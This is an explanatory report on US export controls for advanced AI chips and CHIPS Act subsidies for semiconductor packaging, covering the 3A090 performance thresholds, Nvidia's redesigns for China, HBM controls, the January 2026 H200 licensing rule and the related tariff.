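# US Export Controls on AI Chips and CHIPS Act Funding for Semiconductor Packaging

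## AI chips, packaging and the two policy tools

The US government uses two policies to influence who has the computing power for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. Export controls require sellers to get permission before advanced AI chips go to certain countries and companies, especially Chinese ones. Subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pay part of the cost of semiconductor plants in the United States, including plants for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working chip. These subsidies affect where companies can finish chips and, after some years, how many they can finish. The Commerce Department administers both policies.

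### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that accelerators handle both far better than the general-purpose processors (CPUs) in ordinary computers because most of the arithmetic can be done in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparison, with a rated speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes how the research group converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their speed with that figure.

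A leading developer now needs these chips by the million. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At its theoretical peak speed, the 2025 fleet would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and training, and half to inference (running models) for around a billion users. Demand grows because more customers need more inference and because researchers want to run more and larger experiments. With a million H100-equivalents, a laboratory could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time.

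Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI at 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that roughly 16 million were in operation worldwide, so more than 60 percent of the total served cloud customers, other AI applications and smaller developers. An export rule on accelerators affects all of these users as well as the frontier laboratories.

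### From design to server

Nvidia's new Rubin processor is a good chip to follow through the supply chain. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the chip but, according to the *Business* section of its February 2026 annual report, contracts out every phase of manufacturing.

The design goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. In Taiwan, TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with its 3-nanometre process and cuts the wafers into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. Nvidia also lists Samsung among its foundries, but TSMC makes the logic wafers for the leading American AI chips.

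High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in separate factories, consists of stacked memory dies. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it in quantity. The amount in each accelerator has risen quickly, from 141 gigabytes in Nvidia's H200 to 288 in its later B300, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory is now by far the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimates that its share of chip component spending by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent and logic dies stayed near 13 or 14 percent.

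The memory stacks then go to TSMC's packaging plants, also in Taiwan. There TSMC joins two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks, each 12 dies high, into one Rubin package with 336 billion transistors, as The Indian Express reported in 2026. The United States has only about 3 percent of the world's chip packaging of all kinds, and even the dies that TSMC makes in Arizona go to Taiwan for packaging.

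Testing a finished package is harder than testing a bare chip, because the parts sit so close together that inspectors cannot check the joints by eye. *National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program*, from NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, lists testing and repair among the unsolved technical problems. Nvidia hires contractors such as Fabrinet and Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron to assemble and test its final products. Many other chip designers use outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies, such as ASE of Taiwan or Amkor of the United States. The packaged chips then go into servers. In the Blackwell generation, which preceded Rubin, Nvidia connects 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs in one liquid-cooled system, and a data centre operator links many such systems by high-speed network.

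A shortage at any step holds up the rest. Packaging was the tightest step from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four big American designers took nearly all of TSMC's output of CoWoS, its main packaging process for AI chips. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer than packaging. Epoch AI found that over 2025 the four designers consumed more than 90 percent of CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic dies. Phone and PC makers also buy advanced logic, so an AI company can get more wafers by outbidding them. Almost nobody outside AI buys CoWoS or HBM, so more output has to come from new capacity. Packaging later fell short again, according to Handel Jones, an analyst at International Business Strategies, who told The Indian Express that he estimated CoWoS production was about 30 percent short of demand.

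### How CoWoS works

CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which is the order of assembly. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes a first stage, chip on wafer, in which the packaging plant uses tiny metal contacts called microbumps to bond several dies side by side onto an interposer. The interposer is a thin layer of silicon that contains dense wiring. Signals between the processor and the memory travel very short distances sideways through this wiring, and thousands of vertical connections lead down to the interposer's underside. In the second stage, the plant bonds the interposer and its dies to a substrate, a larger base of plastic, glass fibre and copper that connects the package to the circuit board.

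Size is the main engineering limit. A lithography machine can print only a limited area, called a reticle, in one exposure, and a single die cannot be larger than that. Designers who want a bigger processor have to join two or more dies on an interposer that is bigger still. TSMC's full silicon interposer, CoWoS-S, can reach 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres, according to TSMC's *CoWoS*. Larger packages need a different construction. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, which are more flexible but have coarser wiring, at least 2 micrometres wide. CoWoS-L puts small silicon chips only where the dies need the densest connections and uses a moulded material for the rest. TSMC now produces 5.5-reticle packages in volume, more than 98 percent of which work, and expects to exceed 14 reticles by 2029, TrendForce reports.

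Conventional packaging cannot move data between a processor and its memory fast enough. A conventional plant wraps a die in protective plastic and adds connectors, and the circuit board carries signals between packages. This leaves the processor and memory too far apart, with too few wires between them, so the processor waits for data. TVBS, a Taiwanese broadcaster, calls this a bandwidth wall. ASE says its advanced process has about 50 times the interconnect density of traditional flip-chip packaging, in which the die sits face down on solder bumps, and over 200 times with silicon bridges added. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, but even a much smaller advantage would rule out conventional lines for a chip like Rubin. An advanced package may cost $500, compared with about $40 for a simpler one.

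Other advanced processes are a more serious alternative. Intel's EMIB embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full-size interposer, which should make it cheaper than CoWoS if yields are equal. Intel plans high-volume production of its newest version, EMIB-T, for customers who will need it in 2027, but its performance and reliability at scale are still unproven. A designer can also avoid the problem from the start, as the startup Majestic Labs is trying to do with an AI processor that uses simpler packaging and cheaper memory. These options help little with a chip already designed for CoWoS, because designing an interposer alone can take months. Jones estimates that TSMC does about 95 percent of all advanced packaging.

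### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first finds the item's entry on a control list. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 if they exceed certain performance thresholds, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) falls under 3A090.c, and servers containing the chips fall under 4A090. The exporter then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. The chip rules are strictest for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They are equally strict for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, wherever the companies operate.

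Where the regulations require a licence, the company must apply to BIS and wait for a decision. BIS normally refuses applications subject to a presumption of denial and decides those under case-by-case review on their individual facts. After the first shipment, a later owner may also need a licence to send the chip to a third country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. Penalties can exceed the value of the trade. In February 2026, the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment it had shipped to a listed Chinese company without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

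TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, so controls on goods leaving American ports would miss nearly all of them. The US bases its claim to authority over these chips largely on the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. Section 734.9 of the EAR sets the tests for bringing a foreign-made item under US rules, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Rules on Foreign-Made Goods to Be Amended* explains. In outline, an item can qualify if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which such a product is a major component. The second test applies widely because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software.

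A recent case against the German company Bosch shows how far the rule reaches. Two German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software with equipment derived from US technology, and Bosch sold about $72 million worth to the Chinese company Huawei without a US licence. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to a penalty of about $36 million. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, argues that each expansion of the rule increases its tension with international and domestic law, but that companies are unlikely to challenge it in court and win. The practical course for a foundry or packaging company is therefore to comply.

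For years the EAR covered goods, software and technology but not services. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider sends nothing to the user. So a Chinese company could use a foreign data centre to access chips that it might not have been allowed to import. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill in Congress to give it the power to control remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed legislation to do so.

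### The CHIPS and Science Act

Congress provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. This included $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, $13.2 billion for research and workforce development, and $500 million for international security and supply chain work, according to the White House's *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022). The $11 billion often cited for research is the part that the Commerce Department runs. The act also created a tax credit, which was 25 percent of qualifying capital spending when the act passed.

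The $39 billion can go to building, expanding or modernising plants for fabrication, assembly, testing or advanced packaging, so packaging projects compete with chip factories for the same fund. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that up to $6 billion of it can cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees. Officials choose which projects receive grants and loans and negotiate the terms, whereas any company that meets the conditions can claim the tax credit on its tax return.

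Packaging has its own research programme, the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program (NAPMP), which has finalised $300 million in awards for substrates and materials. In July 2024, Commerce announced plans for up to $1.6 billion in further work in areas such as cooling, power delivery and design software (Converge Digest, *CHIPS R&D Office offers $1.6 Billion for Advanced Packaging*, 2024). The Trump administration has since changed how the government uses the CHIPS Act. President Trump objects to grants for chipmakers, and has pressed for equity stakes in American companies and threatened foreign ones with tariffs.

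Export controls can work within weeks, but they redistribute existing supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were consuming nearly all the world's HBM, according to Epoch AI. It attributes this to both the designers' growing demand and the loss of Chinese buyers. A subsidised packaging plant would increase supply, but only once it is running, and the subsidy alone does not determine who buys the finished chips. A January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China addresses both supply and who receives it. Exporters must certify that making these chips will not divert foundry capacity from American customers who want similar or better ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a condition that would have little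 purpose if capacity were plentiful.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

- August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act. The government also announces licence requirements that stop Nvidia from freely selling its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia.
- 7 October 2022: BIS releases its first broad controls on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and semiconductor manufacturing, which it later revised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
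- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens these controls with the stated aim of limiting China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia's A800 and H800 now need licences too.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds HBM to the control list and creates two new foreign direct product rules, summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries. A day later comes a rule on customer checks by foundries and OSATs, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
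- April and May 2025: The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip, and Nvidia takes a $4.5 billion charge. BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and stops enforcing it.
- August 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declares that Natcast, the nonprofit chosen to oversee $7.4 billion in CHIPS Act research money, was created illegally, and takes the money back. Natcast disputes this but later disbands.
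- January 2026: BIS moves applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- July 2026: BIS lets the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without a licence.
- 19 November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes its rule on remote access to what it now calls "super intelligence (SI)" chips, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule also tightens the conditions for foundries and OSATs and extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

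## Deciding which chips need a licence

The regulations define controlled chips by technical limits, not by name, so any company's new model needs a licence if it exceeds those limits. Exporters can check this before shipping. Since 2022 BIS has used four properties: arithmetic speed, speed per unit of silicon area, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor reads its memory) and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips). Nvidia has twice redesigned products for China to fit the limits in force at the time.

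### What a regulator can measure

Arithmetic speed is the natural starting point because developers can estimate in advance how many operations a training run will take. Manufacturers publish each chip's speed, and officials can add the speeds up across many chips. The official measure is total processing performance (TPP). The November 2026 limit on remote access is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But TPP is a theoretical peak, and real programs often run well below it because the processor is waiting for data.

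Memory bandwidth matters most for inference. When a language model writes text, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token (a word or part of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user, and faster arithmetic would not help. An operator who serves many users at once can use each read for all of them, which makes arithmetic the constraint again. A limit on arithmetic alone therefore restrains training more than inference.

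Interconnect bandwidth matters for large training runs, in which thousands of chips exchange results after each step and sit idle if the links are slow. A limit on bandwidth alone works poorly because a manufacturer can cheaply slow the links of an existing design without changing the rest of the chip. The buyer's engineers can then recover part of the lost performance by writing software that exchanges less data.

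Performance density is the regulations' term for speed per unit of area. Users care about total speed and have no direct interest in density, but the regulations use it to stop buyers from assembling the same total out of smaller parts.

### The formulas and the current thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the full text of entry 3A090 in February 2025. The November 2026 rule changed destinations and end uses but left the chips' technical parameters alone, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes. The formula for arithmetic speed is:

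TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Data sheets conventionally count this as two operations, so their figures already include the factor of 2, and an exporter only has to multiply by the bit length.

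Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, which puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of about 15,832. If the results differ, the highest is used. The regulation requires speeds measured without sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. Nvidia's headline 8-bit figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion, assumes sparsity, so using it would give twice the correct TPP.

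The second formula is:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the silicon surface, and foundries use them in modern processes. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older production line.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
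|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it meets any one row. Data-centre chips under 3A090.b can use a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). For China and other arms-embargoed destinations, the exporter notifies the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Neither paragraph covers a chip below 4,800 TPP that was not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts most gaming and laptop processors, but the fastest gaming chips exceed 4,800 and need notification, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) explained.

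### Six chips against the thresholds

The table applies the formula to the manufacturers' published speeds without sparsity. It uses commonly reported figures for the H20 because Nvidia sold that chip only in China and publicised it less.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
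| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 4,000 | Outside .a and .b |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | 6,000 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 8,000 | 3A090.a |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 at 16 bits | 12,800 | 3,200 | 3A090.a |

Five of the six chips have a TPP far above 4,800, so there is no need to calculate their density. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in its memory, which the TPP formula doesn't include. The Ascend's result matters even though Huawei is Chinese, because a foundry or packaging company outside China may need a US licence to deliver such a chip.

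The H20 is the only close case. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which 3A090.b.1 begins, but 3A090.b.2 starts at 1,600, so whether the chip is controlled depends on its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The H20 uses the H100's die of about 814 square millimetres with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off, so its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. At the same TPP, any die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have brought the chip under control.

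### How chips and rules changed in response to each other

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that reached both of two limits, 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and 600 gigabytes per second of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia's A100, then its standard accelerator, reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that the same rule put much weaker chips, starting at 8 trillion operations per second, in a separate entry with lighter controls. A chip that stayed under either of the two limits avoided the stricter controls, so Nvidia could keep its chips' computing performance and slow their links. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote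 its software to work around the slower links.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect limit in October 2023. The A800 and H800 have the same total processing performance (TPP) as the chips they replaced, so both now exceeded the threshold. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had worked with its technical advisory committees on the new parameters and wanted a simpler calculation. One commenter had complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that firms without that expertise might stop legitimate sales out of caution. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule, but it rewrote the entry.

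With the interconnect limit gone, the obvious next way to avoid the rule was to lower a chip's performance, since the A100 was only 4 percent over the limit. If Nvidia had disabled just enough of the A100 to bring its total processing performance down to 4,799, its performance density on the same 826-square-millimetre die would have been 5.81, slightly under the 5.92 in 3A090.a.2. The chip would then have fallen under 3A090.b, and the government would have had notice of each sale to China and a chance to stop it. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a grey zone, for chips that stay within the limits but defeat the rule's intention.

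Nvidia responded with the H20, which stays below the grey zone as well. Nvidia cut it back far more than the A800. Its arithmetic speed is 15 percent of an H100's, so a buyer would need nearly seven to match one H100 at peak. But it reads memory about 20 percent faster than an H100 and keeps the full-speed links. In the single-user example above, it would read the 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. The 2023 rule made the chip much worse for training but did little to limit this kind of inference.

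The government closed that gap without changing the thresholds. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. Three months later it assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). The regulations allow BIS to impose such a requirement by informing a company directly. Doing so is much faster than issuing a new rule, but it binds only the companies that BIS informs, and a rival with a similar product cannot tell from the published entry whether BIS would require a licence for it.

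### Why smaller dies come under the density limit

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by ordering more, smaller chips. If an H100 were divided into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, well under 4,800. A customer could then connect four of them, or have a packaging plant join the bare dies, to get back to roughly the original performance. But each part would have a quarter of the speed on a quarter of the area, so its performance density would be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's, and 3A090.a.2 would cover it.

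The density limit applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Ten equal parts of an H100 would each have a TPP of 1,583, so neither paragraph would cover them. BIS needs a minimum because a density limit alone would also catch small, efficient processors of little use for frontier AI. Below that minimum, the control depends on how difficult it is to combine the parts. Ten packages need more boards, cables and power than one, and data moves more slowly between packages than within a die. Joining ten bare dies in one package avoids much of this difficulty but requires advanced packaging, so whether a Chinese company would find this approach useful depends partly on which packaging plants it can use.

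The density limits also make compliant chips expensive to build. A product just under 4,800 TPP needs at least 811 square millimetres of modern silicon to stay out of 3A090.a, which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can print. It would need more than 3,000 square millimetres to avoid 3A090.b too. The manufacturer uses about as much silicon for a chip with reduced performance as for an unrestricted one, and silicon that goes into an H20 could have gone into an H100.

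### Why high-bandwidth memory has its own entry

Limits on finished accelerators do not stop a Chinese company from designing its own processor, having it made in China and buying foreign memory for it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the part Chinese suppliers have found hardest to replace. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore added paragraph 3A090.c to control HBM itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (BIS, 2024) justifies the control by citing the memory capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models and supercomputers need, and lists weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance among the uses BIS wants to prevent.

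Memory also needs a licence for Macau and Country Group D:5 if its bandwidth density exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the package or stack. An H200 gets 4,800 gigabytes per second from six stacks, or 800 from each. Each stack measures roughly 11 by 11 millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 6.6, more than three times the limit. An ordinary graphics memory chip reaches about 0.4. Because the gap is so wide, BIS could choose a round number without much risk of catching ordinary graphics memory. The entry applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standards, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by making a non-standard version.

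An exemption covers memory already in one package with a processor, provided that processing is the package's dominant function. This condition prevents suppliers from avoiding the control by mounting memory on a token control chip and selling the pair as a processor. Without the exemption, every accelerator would fall under two entries. From the end of 2024, a Chinese company could get loose HBM stacks only from a licensed supplier, but because of the exemption it could still receive 96 gigabytes of HBM on each H20 without a licence until the April 2025 requirement.

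BIS gave companies until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM rule, which left time for Samsung's large shipments to China that month. BIS knew the risk of delay, since it had defended the speed of its 2022 rule by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts.

### Whether fixed thresholds become outdated

Chip performance rises every year, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary products. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has faced this problem before. According to its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS measured computers by a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance for more than a decade, until the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The current threshold of 4,800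 has stood since October 2022 and is just below the performance of an A100. A B200's performance is 7.5 times the threshold.

The growing gap between the threshold and the newest chips helps a policy meant to keep China behind. A limit of 4,800 TPP would have allowed a Chinese buyer nearly the processing power of an A100 in 2022, but allows only about 13 percent of a B200's now. An ageing threshold becomes a problem if it starts to cover chips that matter little to frontier AI, or if Chinese companies can make better chips than it lets them import. There is little sign of the first problem, because the data-centre test exempts most consumer chips. The second has partly happened, since Huawei's Ascend 910C has more than five times the TPP of an H20. Whether this makes the limit pointless depends on how many Ascends Huawei can produce, because a small supply would not replace large imports.

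Officials have answered the objection in two ways. In 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, called for the agency to keep assessing and updating its rules, by which he meant in practice closing gaps as companies found them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, 2024). His successor, Jeffrey Kessler, also argues that controls should evolve with technology, but he said so in defence of allowing H200 sales to China (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, 2026). Kessler's approach leaves 3A090 as it is and changes how BIS treats applications for older chips. The January 2026 rule does this with separate ceilings of 21,000 TPP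 and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

The stronger objection is that companies can redesign chips to fit the limits. Chinese customers had about a year of A800 and H800 sales before the 2023 rule, and the H20 then remained outside the licence system until April 2025. An annual review, which trade lawyers expected in 2023, would not have prevented these redesigns, because a company can start fitting a product to new limits on the day they appear. Better-chosen limits cannot stop companies from making compliant chips, but they do make those chips less useful to buyers. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic performance, while the H20 lost 85 percent of the H100's.

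Numerical thresholds let exporters, foundries, testing laboratories and BIS's licensing staff reach the same answer from a data sheet on whether a chip needs a licence. A vaguer standard, such as "any chip useful for frontier AI", would be harder to design around, but it would leave exporters, foundries and laboratories guessing and give the licensing staff more decisions to make.

The most useful change to the thresholds would be to add a memory-bandwidth limit for finished data-centre chips, which 3A090 still lacks. BIS already has a workable definition, because the January 2026 rule counts all bandwidth between a processor and its memory, inside or outside the package. A threshold between 2,000 and 4,000 gigabytes per second would cover the H20 but exclude even Nvidia's fastest Blackwell gaming card, which has a bandwidth of about 1,800. It would replace a private instruction to Nvidia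 with a rule for every supplier. Designers would then look for another property that the rule doesn't measure, but a chip limited in processing power, performance density and memory bandwidth would be much less useful to a Chinese AI laboratory.

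## Deciding whether China may buy

When a chip exceeds the 3A090 limits, BIS has to decide whether to license its sale. Its policy on sales to Chinese buyers has changed several times since 2025. As of December 2026, BIS refuses to license Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips but considers applications for the older H200 case by case.

### Four possible policies

The simplest policy is for BIS to refuse every application for a class of chips, because it then has no conditions to enforce. But American companies lose the revenue, and Chinese buyers turn to Huawei, smugglers or chips rented abroad.

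The government can instead let companies sell weaker chips, as it did with the H20. In August 2025, soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, Chinese regulators steered state-backed buyers away from the chip, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports.

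Nvidia also designed the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip for China. The Trump administration had hinted that it might accept a Blackwell chip 30 to 50 percent weaker than the original, but in November 2025 the White House refused the B30A, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. In July 2026 Forkast described the chip as still under government review.

In December 2025 the administration decided to allow sales of the H200, an older chip, to China under conditions. Officials had concluded that these sales could slow China's push to develop its own chips while Blackwell and Rubin remained off limits, Tom's Hardware reports. But an H200 has 44 percent of a B200's TPP, so a buyer with enough space and electricity could match a group of B200s with about 2.3 times as many H200s. A policy of selling older chips therefore needs to limit how many are sold as well as how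 powerful each one is.

Almost no prominent figures support open sale of the newest chips to China, which was the policy before August 2022. Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell and Rubin to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The current dispute is about chips below the newest generation.

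### The January 2026 rule, step by step

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security put it into effect on 15 January 2026. The conditions are:

1. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The H200 passes easily. AMD's MI325X is only 80 below the TPP ceiling, which BIS probably set to admit it. A B200 fails both tests.
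2. The chip must go from the United States to an end user located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, for transfers within China and for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad.
3. The applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users.
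4. Sales to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of US sales of the same product. The rule counts both in total TPP, from the product's US launch to the date of the application.
5. The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user or a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organisations, and may not give such parties remote access. The applicant must describe the buyer's customer checks and physical security, and name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out capacity, it may not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone whom the application does not name, unless BIS agrees.
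6. A laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale must test a sample from every shipment on US soil. It confirms the chip's speed, memory and interconnect figures.

An applicant who meets all of these conditions gets a case-by-case review, which can still end in refusal. Without the certifications, the presumption of denial applies. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

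BIS can check some conditions much more easily than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, whereas the evidence about remote users comes mostly from the Chinese buyer, through an exporter who wants the sale to go ahead. BIS promises to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule gives it no right to inspect the buyer's data centre.

The volume cap is looser than it looks because it counts all US sales since the product's launch. Every H200 has the same TPP, so the cap allows one chip for China for every two that US customers have bought. If Nvidia sold 1.2 million H200s to US customers in 2024 and 2025 and almost none in 2026, as those customers moved to Blackwell, it could still send China 600,000 in 2026. The supply certification is stricter, at least as written. It protects orders for all of the applicant's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not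 export H200s if doing so delayed an American order for Rubin. Whether H200 exports would cause such a delay depends on how much memory and packaging capacity the two products share.

### The 25 percent tariff and the 15 percent revenue share

Trump imposed the tariff separately, in a proclamation dated 14 January 2026 (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff is 25 percent of the value of certain advanced chips imported into the US. Chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs and several other domestic uses are exempt.

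An H200 bound for China qualifies for none of the exemptions. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and BIS will consider only exports from the United States, so the chip has to enter the country and incur the duty before it can go to China. The proclamation also bars importers from reclaiming the duty when they re-export the chip, as they often can with other goods. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that the rule and the proclamation together carry out Trump's promise to allow the sales in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue.

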